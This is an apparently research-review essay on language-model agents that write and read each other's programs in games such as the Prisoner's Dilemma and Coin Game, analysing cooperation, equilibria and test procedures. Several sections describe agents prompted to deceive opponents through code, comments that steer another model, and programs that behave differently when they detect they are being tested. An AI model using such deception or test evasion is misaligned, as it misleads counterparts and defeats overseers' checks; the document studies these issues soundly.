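A useful baseline for these scores is what a model would get by always giving the more common answer. The paper doesn't report how many of the 239 programs are cooperative, so the exact baseline is unknown, though anyone could find it by running the library. It must be at least 50%, which is better than Mistral Small did without reasoning. With its score of 88%, o4-mini makes 70% fewer errors than the baseline if the baseline is 60%, and 60% fewer if it is 70%.

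The models did worse on programs that make random choices, which may be partly due to the test itself. A program that defects at random in 5% of rounds has about a 60% chance of never defecting in ten rounds, so the correct answer can depend on luck.

Even a perfect score on SPARC would leave much of what a player needs to know untested. Tit for tat, grim and unconditional cooperation all count as "yes" because none of them defects first, but always defecting exploits only unconditional cooperation. The library's programs also respond to the history of moves rather than the opponent's code, so a model could classify them all correctly without having to predict a program like CliqueBot, whose action depends on that code.

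This accuracy would probably be high enough to support cooperation between honest players. Suppose half the programs are defectors and all of o4-mini's errors on masked code are defectors it missed. It would then miss 24% of them, and a defector facing it in the one-shot game would expect a payoff of 1.96, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. But the programs in the library weren't written to hide what they do, and an opponent's program might be.

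### Ten meta-rounds of writing and playing

For the writing experiments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two agents play each other, both based on the open model Kimi K2. The agents rewrote their programs ten times, and each of these meta-rounds went as follows in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. Each agent receives its goal, the rules, the record of earlier meta-rounds and the code that its opponent used in the previous one.
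2. It describes a strategy in prose.
3. A second prompt has the model turn the description into a Python function.
4. The two functions play ten rounds. In every round, each function receives both players' past moves, its own text and the opponent's *current* text, and returns "C" or "D".

The other game was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid that holds one coin of each colour. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. A cooperative player therefore takes only coins of its own colour. Famous strategies such as tit for tat help less here, because the program also has to navigate the board.

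Agents had one of three goals. Payoff maximisers tried only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents also tried to score highly, but without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent, including through their code. They were prompted to explain any trick in the prose description, which the opponent never saw, and not in the program. Each pairing ran ten times.

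Agents of every type generally scored best against cooperative opponents. The deceptive agents and payoff maximisers exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. This may be because an agent has to express a trick in code, and the trick then has to work against a program that may have changed since the agent last saw it.

GPT-4o classified how each new program related to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied parts of the opponent's program. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that often wrote programs meant mainly to mislead. From the second meta-round on, GPT-4o found no link to the opponent's previous program in 9.9% of programs. However, GPT-4o also saw the prose descriptions, which can overstate what the programs do.

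### A look-ahead that changes nothing

The only complete program in the paper comes from a deceptive agent playing the Coin Game as blue against a payoff maximiser, red. After reading red's previous program, the agent concluded that red goes for the red coin unless the blue one is much closer. It planned to predict red's next step, choose the best reply and disguise this as a basic strategy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the program as a one-step minimax search, which considers each possible move together with the opponent's reply.

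In condensed form, the program works like this:

```
for each of blue's four moves:
    predict which coin red will head for
    find red's next square on the way there
    b = 1 if blue lands on the blue coin, 2 if on the red coin
    r = 2 if red lands on the blue coin, 1 if on the red coin
    keep this move if b - r is the highest so far
```

The board is a 3×3 grid whose edges wrap around. Suppose blue stands in the centre, with the blue coin directly above and the red coin directly to the right. The table gives the value of $b - r$ for two positions of the red player.

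| Blue's move | Red player in the bottom left corner | Red player in the top left corner |
|---|---|---|
| Up, to the blue coin | 1 | −1 |
| Right, to the red coin | 2 | 0 |
| Down or left | 0 | −2 |

When red is at the bottom left, it can't reach a coin in one step. When red is at the top left, the program predicts that red will take the blue coin, so every score falls by 2. Blue goes right in both cases, which gains it 1 point and makes red lose 2, unless red also reaches the coin there.

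The prediction doesn't affect blue's choice on any board. The part of the program that predicts red's target receives blue's new square but doesn't use it, so the predicted reply is the same for all four moves. The program therefore subtracts the same number from every score, which can't change which is highest. In effect, blue takes the red coin if it is adjacent, otherwise takes the blue coin if that is adjacent, and otherwise makes the first move on the list.

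The prediction also seems wrong. The program passes the two coins in blue's order, so it treats red as a player who wants the blue coin first. This contradicts the agent's analysis, but it doesn't affect the move either.

The program implements little of the planned disguise. It has neither the decoy function nor the misleading comments that the plan called for. It also never uses the text of red's current program, although it receives that text every round. A reader who relied on the plan would have expected a cunning opponent, but the program's strategy is simple and rather greedy.

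### How much the programs read

To measure reading during the game, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use the Opponent Script Access Score. Software marks the input that contains the opponent's code and then follows the mark wherever the information goes. Take these lines, written here as an illustration:

```python
friendly = "return 'C'" in opponent_program_code
if friendly:
    return 'C'
```

The mark passes from `opponent_program_code` to `friendly`, whose value comes from the opponent's code, and then to the `if` statement that depends on `friendly`. A program scores high if it uses the opponent's code in many such places and low if it looks only at past moves. The score doesn't measure how well the program interprets that code. For example, DefectBot would pass the check above if its author added a `return 'C'` line that never runs.

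In both games the score was highest in the first meta-round and then dropped sharply. This makes sense because at the start an agent has no earlier code or results to study, so it can respond to the opponent only by writing a program that reads the opponent's code. In later meta-rounds the agent can study the opponent's last program and build a response into its own new one, but that response is always one meta-round out of date.

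In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs came to use fewer tests and branches as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. But in the Coin Game, the programs became more complex for most of the experiment, because moving around a board takes more code than copying the opponent's last move.

### Reading code or ordinary reciprocity

In a ten-round match, programs can cooperate without reading each other's code. Tit for tat, for instance, needs only the history of moves. The drop in the access score and the spread of simple reciprocal programs both suggest that much of the later cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma came from reciprocity.

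A new calculation with the standard payoffs shows why agents might stop reading. Against a program that always defects, tit for tat gets 9 points in ten rounds, with nothing in the first and 1 in each of the others. A program that recognised the defector from its code and defected throughout would get 10, a gain of 1 point. But a program that wrongly identifies tit for tat as a defector and defects throughout gets 14 points instead of the 30 it would get from mutual cooperation. Defecting against programs identified as defectors therefore raises the score only if more than about 94% of the identifications are correct.

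A one-shot game has no history, so a program can respond only to its opponent's code. Running one-shot games, or repeating the ten-round experiment with the opponent's code hidden, would clearly test whether the models read that code, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report neither experiment.

In a separate experiment, they tried to get programs to rely on code. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program without coordinating. The prompt asked them to cooperate with similar programs and suggested ways to judge similarity, such as comparing how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's text. The programs then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the experiment ran ten times.

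The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But tit for tat, which the prompt suggested as a fallback when the code analysis was inconclusive, would do the same. These figures imply that the programs cooperated in 37 of the remaining 94 moves, which were either opening moves or moves after at least one player had defected. So they often failed to start or restore cooperation.

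The experiment also never paired these programs with one written to exploit them. If a program cooperates whenever "COOPERATE" is the more common word in its opponent's code, DefectBot's author can get it to cooperate by adding a line of text that repeats the word fifty times.

Human programmers had similar trouble writing programs that could read other programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), which describes the tournament between written strategies, reports that the leading entries in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with visible source code ignored their opponents' code because analysing it had proved too fragile. A later tournament gave every program a safe way to simulate its opponent instead.

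Language models also cooperate in repeated games without seeing any code. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and the players' interests weren't completely opposed. *CoopEval* (2026) studies mechanisms that can sustain cooperation, including repetition, reputation and contracts. When better-performing models could spread through the population, 90% to 100% of outcomes were cooperative. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence that the players understood each other's programs.

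### Which goals spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next asked which of the three types of agent would survive if successful types became more common. They used the replicator equation, a standard model from evolutionary game theory:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(A\mathbf{x})_i - \mathbf{x}^{\top}A\mathbf{x}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is type $i$'s share of the population and $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which it changes. The matrix $A$ lists the average payoff of every type against every other, so $(A\mathbf{x})_i$ is what type $i$ earns against the current population, and $\mathbf{x}^{\top}A\mathbf{x}$ is the population's average payoff. A type's share grows if it earns more than that average. The paper prints the equation without the brackets, but then the shares would not keep adding up to 1.

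Ordinary reciprocity already produces two possible endings in this model. Suppose a population contains only tit for tat and unconditional defectors, who play ten-round matches. If tit for tat's share is $x$, it earns

$$30x + 9(1-x) = 9 + 21x,$$

while the defectors earn

$$14x + 10(1-x) = 10 + 4x.$$

Tit for tat grows if its share of the population is above 1/17, or about 6%, and dies out if it is below that. A population of reciprocators and a population of defectors are both stable against small changes.

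The experiment had a similar result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were stable. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers eliminated the other two types whatever the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is effective and easy to write, whereas the Coin Game requires spatial reasoning, which is harder to code.

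Each type is defined by its goal, not its actions, so the success of payoff maximisers doesn't mean that they always took each other's coins. The results also come from one model and depend on average payoffs from a small number of runs, so where two types earn almost the same, a few more runs could change which of them grows. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the surviving outcomes approximate program equilibria, although the equation includes only three types of agent, not every program a player could submit.

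### Programmatic Iterated Best Response

The agents in these experiments had one attempt per meta-round. Lin and colleagues instead let a model test and revise its program against a fixed opponent before the other side responds. Their method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, takes these steps for two agents:

1. Give both agents a starting program.
2. Keep agent 1's program fixed. Show it to a language model, along with the game, and ask for a program for agent 0.
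3. Run the new program in a sandbox. If it crashes, return the error message to the model.
4. Let the two programs play several games, and return the full record of situations, moves and rewards.
5. Use TextGrad, a tool that turns written feedback into edits to a prompt, to improve the instructions, then have the model write again. Repeat this a set number of times.
6. Record the new pair of programs and the sum of their rewards, which Lin and colleagues call social welfare.
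7. Swap the agents' roles and repeat from step 2. At the end, return the recorded pair with the highest social welfare.

All the experiments used o4-mini. Three of the games were small tables in which both agents receive the same payoff. The hardest, the Climbing Game, has these payoffs:

| | Agent 1 plays 0 | Agent 1 plays 1 | Agent 1 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 plays 0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
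| Agent 0 plays 1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 0 plays 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to play 0. But if both are playing 1, an agent that switches to 0 alone would lower its payoff from 7 to −30, so learners that explore by trial and error can easily get stuck playing 1.

In the Climbing Game, the agents immediately reached the optimal social welfare of 22, with each receiving 11. Their final programs are short and always play action 0, regardless of the history. In a simpler coordination game, the agents immediately reached the best possible welfare of 6, and in the third game they found the best outcome after one update.

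Reading the opponent's code can't fully explain this success. The best reply to a program that plays 1 is also to play 1, so agents that only found best replies would stay at 7. Either the starting programs already favoured a better outcome, or the model chose the 11 from the table. Lin and colleagues don't compare their method with a version that hides the opponent's code.

In the comments of their programs, agent 0 asks the other agent to "Please keep playing 0", and agent 1 asks to be matched. Python ignores comments, but the opponent's model reads them when it writes its next reply. These messages are harmless when the agents share interests, but if their interests conflicted, comments would let one agent steer the other's model, which is also a risk in prompt games. Software could remove comments before passing the code on, as the masked version of SPARC does.

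The fourth task, Level-Based Foraging, was much harder. Two agents move around a grid of 25 squares with up to two pieces of food, and both must load the same piece at the same time to collect it. Some games came close to the best observed score of about 0.554, but the average varied widely from one update to the next and fell toward the end. The code crashed at some updates and produced no score. The method returned the programs from the 16th update. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the results aren't yet stable.

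All four tasks reward the agents for the same thing. The original foraging game includes some competition, but Lin and colleagues changed it so that both agents are needed to collect any piece of food. They say that sharing code openly is reasonable when nobody has a reason to deceive, or when one system plays both sides of a game of pure conflict.

The method would not produce cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Its finished programs don't take the opponent's code as input, so they can't respond when the opponent changes its program. Suppose both agents start by always cooperating. Agent 0's best reply is to defect, which makes the total payoff 5. Agent 1 then defects as well, and the total falls to 2. The last step picks the pair of programs with the highest total, which is the one in which agent 0 exploits agent 1.

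### Does seeing the code help a competitor?

Some newer experiments compare players who can see an opponent's code with players who can't. These experiments use competitive games, where reading the code helps a player find a way to win.

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs for six competitive games and revise them between rounds. Normally the models couldn't see each other's code. In one variant, three models played Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory. Each model could read its opponent's program from the previous round.

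| Model | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from hidden code, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 |

GPT-5 read its opponents' code least and improved the most. It was already the strongest of the three models in this setting and could have gained for other reasons, so this doesn't show that reading code is harmful. But access to code clearly wasn't enough for Claude or Gemini to improve their results. As in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the available code was from the previous round.

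*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) removed that delay by keeping the opponent fixed. Five models each wrote programs to beat 20 opponents across four games. They had five rounds to improve and saw the results after each one. In one condition they knew only the rules, in another they also received the opponent's real code, and in the third they received a reconstruction of it. All five models won most often with the real code and least often with only the rules.

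The advantage was largest for models that did badly without the code. GPT-5 gained a lot from the code in the first round, but the gain shrank as GPT-5 without it learned from its results. Weaker models learned little from playing, so the code remained useful to them throughout. This fits the decline in code reading in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games. A capable player can learn much of what it needs from an opponent's behaviour if it has enough rounds.

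The reconstructions came from a separate task in which models watched a hidden program play, wrote opponents to provoke informative behaviour, and then tried to write a program that made the same moves. A model's score is the share of the initial difference in moves that its best attempt eliminated. Scores ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5 with a basic set of tools. GPT-5.5 reached 83% with OpenAI's Codex tools and more reasoning.

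A player that keeps its code private may therefore reveal much of its strategy through repeated play. But the hidden programs in this test didn't adapt or try to conceal anything. Rahmani and colleagues also caution that rare situations can matter even when they have little effect on the score. A program that reproduces an opponent's moves in 99% of situations could still miss the one input that makes the opponent defect.

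### Newer models and larger groups

Several studies from 2026 extend the work of Willis and colleagues, who had models write strategies in prose and converted them into Python. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* applies their protocol to four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Not a Monolith* compares strategies from four Chinese models and finds that the cooperative equilibria differ between laboratories. Its data include a second set of programs that DeepSeek converted from prose, which helps separate the effect of a strategy from the effect of the model that codes it.

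*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studies much larger groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies, half of them putting the agent's own welfare first and half the group's. The programs take only the history of the game as input, not the other players' code. The researchers kept programs that ran even if their strategic logic was faulty, because a model would really submit programs with such mistakes. Willis and colleagues, by contrast, had repaired or replaced programs with bugs.

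More players can also make competition less predictable. When Yang and colleagues ran Core War tournaments with six models, the winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% in tournaments with two. None of the six could see the others' code. If the code were visible, each player would have five programs to analyse, each of which might respond to all the others.

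Giving everyone the same program makes cooperation in groups easier. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a single Python program that every agent in the group then runs. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) takes the same approach, and its programs divide up territory or take turns at duties. The model receives feedback on the average reward and on other measures of how well the group is doing. Since no agent can switch to another program, these experiments show that a model can write a good plan for a group, but not that self-interested players would follow it.

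Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner propose, as a further step, using reinforcement learning to train the models themselves on the payoffs, but they don't do this. The players in Todorov and colleagues' games do learn, by making small adjustments to the numbers they submit, not to a language model that writes code.

Duclaux and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of transparency from that of repetition. In their model, each program receives a list of probabilities for which program the opponent submitted. With full transparency, the correct program has probability 1. If there is no transparency, the list is the same whatever the opponent submits, and the game is the ordinary one. Between these extremes, the list might show only which family of models the opponent belongs to.

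In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed equilibria to support more cooperation and led replicator dynamics to select more of it. The programs search for proofs about each other, and no language model writes them.

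## Testing whether the result is an equilibrium

Replicator dynamics compares only programs already in the population. A program equilibrium requires that no player can gain by switching to any other program, and nobody can list all the alternatives.

For two CliqueBots, a short argument covers every alternative program, because they all get the same response. A language model that reads the opponent's program may respond differently to each one, so there is no such argument and the organiser has to collect evidence. Finding one profitable alternative shows that a pair isn't an equilibrium, but testing a thousand programs without finding one doesn't prove that it is.

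### Programs that were never in the population

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found populations in which three agent types had stable shares. In the replicator equation, a type's growth is proportional to its current share, so a type that starts at zero stays at zero however much it would earn. Stability among three types therefore doesn't show whether a fourth would spread if it were introduced.

Suppose a share $x$ of the population plays DUPOC and everyone else cooperates unconditionally. With the standard payoffs, everyone gets 3 whatever $x$ is, so the shares don't change. A newcomer playing DefectBot would get 1 against DUPOC and 5 against the others, an average of $5 - 4x$. This is more than 3 when $x$ is below one half, and nothing in the dynamics keeps $x$ above that.

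Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. Most ended as a mixture of DUPOC, unconditional cooperators and a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. These three earn the same against each other, but they don't resist invasion equally well. Some of the eight could invade a population of only unconditional cooperators, and one could invade a population of only the third program. None of the eight earns more against DUPOC than DUPOC earns against itself.

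The equilibria among the eight programs fall into three groups: full cooperation, full defection, and a single equilibrium in which the players randomise and both cooperate 11/18 of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. But this calculation covers only those eight programs. In simulations with two more programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

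### Searching for a better reply

A search for best replies fixes the opponent's program and looks for the program that earns the most against it. This is easiest in the games Todorov and colleagues study, where each player submits one number $\theta_i$ and cooperates with probability $\sigma(\theta_i + \gamma\theta_{-i})$. Todorov and colleagues first observe the numbers that learning ends at, then fix one player's number at that value and try every number for the other player.

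The second step can overturn the result of the first, as a new calculation with the standard payoffs shows. Let $\gamma$ be 0.8, and let players submit any number from −5 to 5. If both start at 0 and repeatedly take small steps that raise their own payoff, both reach 5 and get almost exactly 3. But if player 2 stays at 5 and player 1 switches to −4.4, player 1 gets about 3.53, because player 1 then cooperates 40% of the time while player 2 still cooperates 81% of the time. Small steps don't lead there, because player 1's payoff falls slightly at first as its number drops below 5.

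The cooperative endpoint passes Todorov and colleagues' test when the response to the opponent's number is stronger. They also found that a neural network didn't reliably discover cooperation when it had to learn from scratch how strongly to respond to that number, although it did reach cooperation from a more favourable start. So a cooperative equilibrium may exist even if a training run ends in defection.

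Nobody can try every program in this way, but a language model can write candidates, as in Hennes and colleagues' method. Their basic version stops revising once the new program no longer loses. That makes sense in a zero-sum game, but an equilibrium test has to keep looking for the highest payoff. Some searches should also start from the submitted program and look for small changes that make it defect while the opponent still cooperates.

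A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues explains why such changes matter. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it has submitted and for any action in the game, it can switch to a program that takes that action and looks the same to the opponent. If both players can do this, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves mutual defection. A private prompt can be enough to give a player undetectable deviations, in which case a long search is unnecessary.

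Testing a program on sample inputs doesn't rule out such deviations, since the program can behave differently on other inputs. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter cheating only if a program can't distinguish them from the real game, and some current models can often detect when they are in a simulation.

### How accurate the reader has to be

The calculation for a reader of weights applies equally to a model that reads prompts or code. If the reader recognises cooperators with probability $a$ and takes a defector's text for a cooperator's with probability $b$, switching to that text doesn't pay as long as

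$$b \le \frac{a(3-a)}{4}.$$

| Cooperators recognised ($a$) | Payoff to each cooperator | Highest $b$ at which defecting doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 2.61 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.31 |

These limits are harder to meet than they look, because $b$ is the error rate on the most misleading text a defector can find. Suppose two readers both recognise 90% of cooperators. The first accepts each defecting text 20% of the time, so a defector has an expected payoff of 1.8. The second accepts defecting texts only 2% of the time on average, but it accepts one particular wording 60% of the time, so a defector who uses that wording has an expected payoff of 3.4. Only the first reader can sustain cooperation, even though the second is more accurate on average.

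An author may not need much skill to find such a wording. If 1% of defecting texts get past the reader more than 47% of the time, an author who tries 200 unrelated texts has an 87% chance of finding at least one.

A deviator could also cooperate some of the time, which might make the deception harder to spot. A program that cooperates half the time and passes as a cooperator with probability $r$ has an expected payoff of $0.5 + 3.5r$. With $a$ at 0.9, it does better than an honest program if $r$ is above about 0.68, compared with 0.47 for a complete defector.

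The rock-paper-scissors results of Hennes and colleagues show that average and worst-case performance can differ widely. A language model that predicted its opponent's next throw won by an average of 193.2 points per match against the 43 competition programs, but lost by 67.2 to the one it did worst against. Strategies from an evolutionary search won by an average of only 50.5, but their worst loss was 25.2, with a wide error range of 20.3. An opponent who can choose any program would choose the one that does best against the strategy, so the worst case is what matters, and these figures cover only 43 programs.

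The average agreement between readers can also mislead. In a nine-strategy tournament reported in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Claude Opus 4.6 decided all 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same decision in 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 in 78. All the disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as whether a strategy's conditions count as reciprocal. None of the nine strategies was a disguised defector, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how the models would handle one.

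Authors in that tournament also stood to lose much more when others misread their texts than when their own strategies shared with the wrong recipient. With 60 units to divide, receiving a share added about five times as much to an author's payoff as giving one took away.

When programs have only partial information about their opponent's identity, a small increase in that information can switch the outcome from defection to cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. One set of programs cooperated only if they assigned a probability of at least 80% to the opponent being one they would cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that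 required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

### What models do when there is nothing to read

A model might cooperate for reasons unrelated to the opponent's program, such as a habit from training or the wording of the prompt. Before concluding that a model cooperates because it read the opponent's program, a researcher needs to know how often the same model cooperates without a program to read.

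*CoopEval* provides such a baseline for four one-shot games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game in which players can contribute to a common pool. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, with or without reasoning, defected consistently, in most cases 100% of the time. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, though it contributed in only about 20% of its decisions in the three-player game. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, the models averaged 0.07.

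The same result in a program game would therefore mean different things for different models. Cooperating in half of its games would be normal for GPT-4o, but for GPT-5.2 it would mean that something in the program game had changed its behaviour. The cause might still not be the content of the opponent's program, since any long text about cooperation could make a model more cooperative. A stricter control would give the model an unrelated text of the same length.

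The baseline also has to use the same prompt as the program game. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" turned three of five models into near-constant defectors in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Five strategies and an exact test

Pal and colleagues also tested whether the models' strategies were equilibria, without searching for opponents. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 what they would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each model answered each question 50 times. The researchers used the standard payoffs and called the two actions L and R.

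The answers give five probabilities of cooperating, which are enough to calculate how the strategy would do against any opponent. The strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. In an infinitely long game, all five strategies met this condition. When every round had a 1% chance of being the last, only GPT-4o's and Llama's did.

Claude's failure was tiny. Its strategy, Forgiver, starts by cooperating and defects only if it cooperated in the previous round and the opponent didn't. An opponent that always defects therefore gets 5, then 1, then 5 again, and so on. In an infinite game this averages 3, the same as cooperating. But if the game ends after each round with probability $w$, the 5 counts for slightly more because it comes first, and the defector's average per round becomes

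$$\frac{5 + (1-w)}{1 + (1-w)} = \frac{6-w}{2-w}.$$

This is 3.01 when $w$ is 1% and 3.67 when it is 50%. Claude played Forgiver in both cases. A gain of 0.01 and a gain of 0.67 both lead to the verdict "not an equilibrium", so a test should report the size of the largest gain it finds.

Forgiver also won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues held among the five models' strategies, including games against copies. A tournament measures performance against the other entrants, which in this case almost always cooperated in the first round. An equilibrium test must also include opponents that were not in the tournament.

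Gemini's and Llama's strategies were no longer equilibria when the prompt described the last two rounds instead of one. Applying this exact test to a program game would require a probability of cooperating for every possible opponent's program, not just for five situations.

### A test procedure

When no exact test is available, five experiments can distinguish between most explanations for cooperation. All but the search apply only to one-shot games, because cooperation in repeated games may come from ordinary reciprocity.

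| Test | What to change | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Give the model a different opponent's program and keep everything else the same | It cooperates as often with defectors as with conditional cooperators |
| Rewrite | Paraphrase the opponent's prompt, rename variables in its code or reorder its network's hidden units | The model's action changes although the opponent's behaviour hasn't |
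| Hide | Remove the opponent's program or replace it with unrelated text | Cooperation stays at the same level |
| Search | Let people and models look for better replies, using anything the rules permit | Some program earns more than the submitted one |
| New game | Change the payoffs, the labels and the structure of the game | The model repeats a familiar strategy where another pays more |

The swap test gives estimates of $a$ and $b$. It works best with pairs of programs that differ as little as possible, for example by a single "not", so that the model can't rely on a friendly tone. The number of runs also matters, because if a defecting text never fools the reader in 50 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%.

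CliqueBot fails the rewrite test by design, although two CliqueBots are an equilibrium. Failing the test means that cooperation is fragile, not that a player could gain by switching. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* tries to make the test precise by requiring a strategy to treat "behaviorally equivalent" opponents alike. But it counts two opponents as equivalent only if every strategy in the tournament, including the one under test, treats them alike, so every strategy passes automatically. A usable version would compare only what the two opponents do, on as many inputs as possible.

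If a model plays the same way when the program is hidden, it isn't using the program, at least in that game. In a one-shot game with the program hidden, the *CoopEval* models other than GPT-4o would probably defect.

No search will find a profitable deviation from two DefectBots, so the search has to be combined with the swap and hide tests, which show whether there is any conditional cooperation to explain. A report of the search should give the best payoff found, the number of attempts and the kinds of program covered. In prompt games, the search should include texts that try to steer the interpreter, unless the organiser can reliably keep them out.

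Testing models on unfamiliar games helps to distinguish calculation from memory. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, possibly because it is simple or because it appears often in their training data. Crayton scored problems with a well-known solution separately from those without one. Crayton also cites a 2026 study by Sinishaw and colleagues in which models' success at matching Nash equilibria depended on the structure of the game rather than the size of the model. Testing a larger model is therefore not a substitute for testing on a wider range of games.

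Pal and colleagues give an example of a model that didn't adapt its strategy to the payoffs. In one series of games, mutual cooperation gave each player 10, mutual defection gave each $x$, and defecting on a cooperator gave the defector $10 + x$. Claude played Forgiver for every value of $x$ below 10. In a long game against Forgiver, an opponent that always defects averages $5 + x$ per round, so at $x = 9$ it gets 14 instead of the 10 it would get from mutual cooperation.

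### Who the player is

An equilibrium test also depends on what each player can change. In *CoopEval*'s game between users, each user picks a model from a list. With six models, a tester can calculate the payoffs for every pair and check every possible switch. If users can also write prompts, edit the model's code or submit their own program, their options are practically unlimited.

Whether a behaviour is an equilibrium can depend on which strategies users may choose. In Pal and colleagues' main experiment, the strategies of Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama all cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. Any two of them therefore cooperate throughout and get 3 each, so a user who can only choose among those four has no reason to switch. But if each round has a 1% chance of being the last, a user facing Claude who can submit an always-defecting program instead would get 3.01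 by doing so.

Alternatively, the model could be the player. The designer has then already chosen the model and its goal, and the allowed changes are the programs the model might write. If the model misses an exploit, its program may look like an equilibrium until the designer or a better model finds the exploit. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's population experiments, the choice was between three goals, which is closer to a designer's decision than to a model's choice of program.

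The test also has to use the preferences of whoever chooses the program. A designer who cares about other people's results may prefer a program that a selfish designer would replace. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* calculates that a designer who puts a weight above about 0.2 on the total welfare of all players, and the rest on their own payoff, would share even with recipients who never share back. A test that counted only the designer's own payoff would wrongly classify that choice as a mistake.

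When both players rent the same model, its provider can change both programs at once. Both players get 3 if the provider retrains the model to cooperate and 1 if it retrains the model to defect. A provider who wants its customers to do well would choose cooperation even if neither program could read the other. Rapoport's argument attributed this choice to two perfectly rational players, but here it needs no assumption about rationality, because one company makes it for both. Mutual cooperation isn't a program equilibrium, though, if either customer can add a private instruction to defect.
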